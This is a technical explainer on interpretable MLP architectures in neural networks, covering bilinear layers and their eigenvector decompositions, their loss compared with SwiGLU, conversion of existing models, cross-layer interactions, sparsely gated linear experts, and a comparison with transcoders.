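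They also tried a task with a known answer. A bilinear classifier had to recognize images that resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with light and dark swapped. The classifier had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target image. Because the layer squares the dot product of the eigenvector and the input, one eigenvector can recognize both the image and its negative.

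In language models the results are less complete. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used sparse autoencoder features as the output directions. One feature responds to negations such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good" when the context would otherwise suggest negative ones. Its matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. As in the "bonjour" example, negation or negative sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. Negation and negative sentiment together strongly activate the positive eigenvector.

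The two eigenvectors' combined output had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. On inputs where the feature was active, the correlation was 0.76, or about 58% of the variance. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but in three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

That result depends on the sparse autoencoder as well as the weights. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. In deep models, the method therefore still relies on data to choose the output directions.

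Eigenvectors can also mix meanings. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues studied the word "swim" in a one-layer language model. One eigenvector responded to aquatic animals, but the strongest positive one responded both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, since "swim" can begin "swimsuit". These eigenvectors are perpendicular, which is mathematically convenient, but the directions that represent concepts need not be.

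*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies quadratic functions to the activations of language models instead of changing their MLPs. It finds curved structures that a single direction cannot represent. The subspaces it recovers are stable, but the individual components within them differ between runs. The method describes what an ordinary model represents, but not how the model's MLPs compute it.

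### What removing the activation function costs

Shazeer's bilinear layer had come close to SwiGLU, and Pearce and colleagues compared them again in six-layer TinyStories models. These are the final losses:

| Layer | Same amount of data | Same training time |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReLU-gated | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.321 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. The bilinear layer ran fast enough to offset this, but more efficient code for SwiGLU could restore its advantage.

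In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs trained models with about 500 million parameters and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well. When he also replaced softmax attention with a polynomial version, the model needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. The changes hurt smaller models much more, but Riggs suspects that the training settings favoured softmax attention at that size. He did not measure how the gap changes with scale, so these experiments don't show whether a frontier model could use bilinear layers without performing much worse.

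Converting an existing model takes less training than starting from scratch. Pearce and colleagues gradually turned SiLU into a linear function in TinyLlama by lowering the β of the Swish family from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained the model on another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a model that kept SiLU and received the same training, a rise of about 5% in perplexity. The conversion used 400 million tokens in total, compared with 3 trillion for TinyLlama's original training. But the tensors then describe the converted model, and the experiment does not show that its layers still compute their outputs in the same way as the original's.

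### Interactions across layers

One bilinear layer multiplies the parts of its input in pairs. If 100 earlier components wrote to the residual stream, there are 5,050 pairs, counting each component with itself. A second bilinear layer can multiply two such pairs, so its output depends on combinations of up to four components, of which there are about 4.4 million. The maximum number of factors in a product doubles with each layer, reaching 4,096 after 12 layers.

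In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer image classifier by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. This produces a tree with d branches at every step. At d = 512, a six-layer model would have about 1.8 × 10^16 eigenvectors in its first layer. They did not expect the method, which also leaves out attention, to scale to large models without improvements.

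*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) keeps one tensor per layer instead of writing out the huge combined tensor, and uses those smaller tensors to calculate some properties of the whole model, such as how similar it is to another model. This works for transformers whose attention is also bilinear. It makes the calculations feasible, but anyone who wants to understand the model still has to find the few important interactions among an enormous number. For ordinary transformers, Tarasov and colleagues' TensorLens method writes the whole model as a single tensor, but that tensor changes with the input, as an effective matrix does.

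### Linear units with sparse gates

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, changed the architecture in a way that combines explicit gates with sparsity. A small network scores a large pool of hidden units and selects eight, and the layer computes

y = Σ_i g_i v_i w_iᵀ x

where g_i is a unit's gate, w_i its input weights and v_i its output weights. The full layer adds up several such groups. For a given set of gates the layer is exactly linear, and each group contributes a matrix of rank at most eight.

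In models with 1.2 billion parameters, this layer reached a perplexity of 18.2. Adding an activation function to the units worsened perplexity to 20.6–21.1, depending on the function, so the selection step evidently provides enough nonlinearity. The design was also competitive with SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts layers at equal compute in models with up to 4 billion parameters. However, Schug measured compute by counting arithmetic operations, and current chips are much better at dense computation, so training may not be faster.

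The gates showed some recognizable structure in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug compared the gate vectors of different tokens and found that names had similar gates. The nearest neighbours of "dog" included other animals, but those of "wore" had no obvious connection to the word. Schug also copied gates from one prompt, such as "The turtle was", into a prompt about a different noun. The predicted adjective shifted moderately towards the one predicted for the first prompt. Copying the gates at the noun had a larger effect than copying them at the last word. This experiment tests the gates separately from the values they multiply, which is difficult in an ordinary GELU layer.

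### Comparing the two approaches

Transcoders and MOLTs work on existing models, but they describe an imitation of the MLP layer. If the imitation's Jacobian differs greatly from the original's, a small change to the input may affect the two differently. A bilinear layer's tensor describes the layer exactly, but most deployed models use SwiGLU layers instead. Auditing an existing model therefore means either accepting approximation errors or converting the model and auditing the result.

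The two approaches also differ in how many weights they need and how many units they use per token. The transcoder that Oldfield and colleagues trained for an MLP in Llama 3.2 3B has 98,304 features and eight times as many weights as the MLP, but only a few dozen features need to be active for any token. A bilinear layer with the same dimensions as the MLP would need no extra weights, but all 8,192 of its hidden units would generally contribute to every output. Eigenvectors give a shorter description of how the bilinear layer computes one output direction, but covering all 3,072 output coordinates would take about 9.4 million of them.

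A bilinear gate's value has a more direct explanation than a transcoder feature's. If one part of the input contributes 3 to a gate and another contributes −5, the gate is −2, and removing the second part raises it by exactly 5. This is true whatever the rest of the input is, as long as the normalization scale stays fixed. A transcoder feature also adds up its inputs, but then applies a threshold. At −2 the feature is off, and whether a change switches it on depends on everything else that contributes to it.

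The threshold also makes a transcoder's explanation short, because it lets us ignore the features that are off. We can also ignore the units that are off in Schug's layer, but it is harder to isolate why a unit is on. A unit is on only if its score is among the highest, so a full explanation has to include why the other units scored lower.
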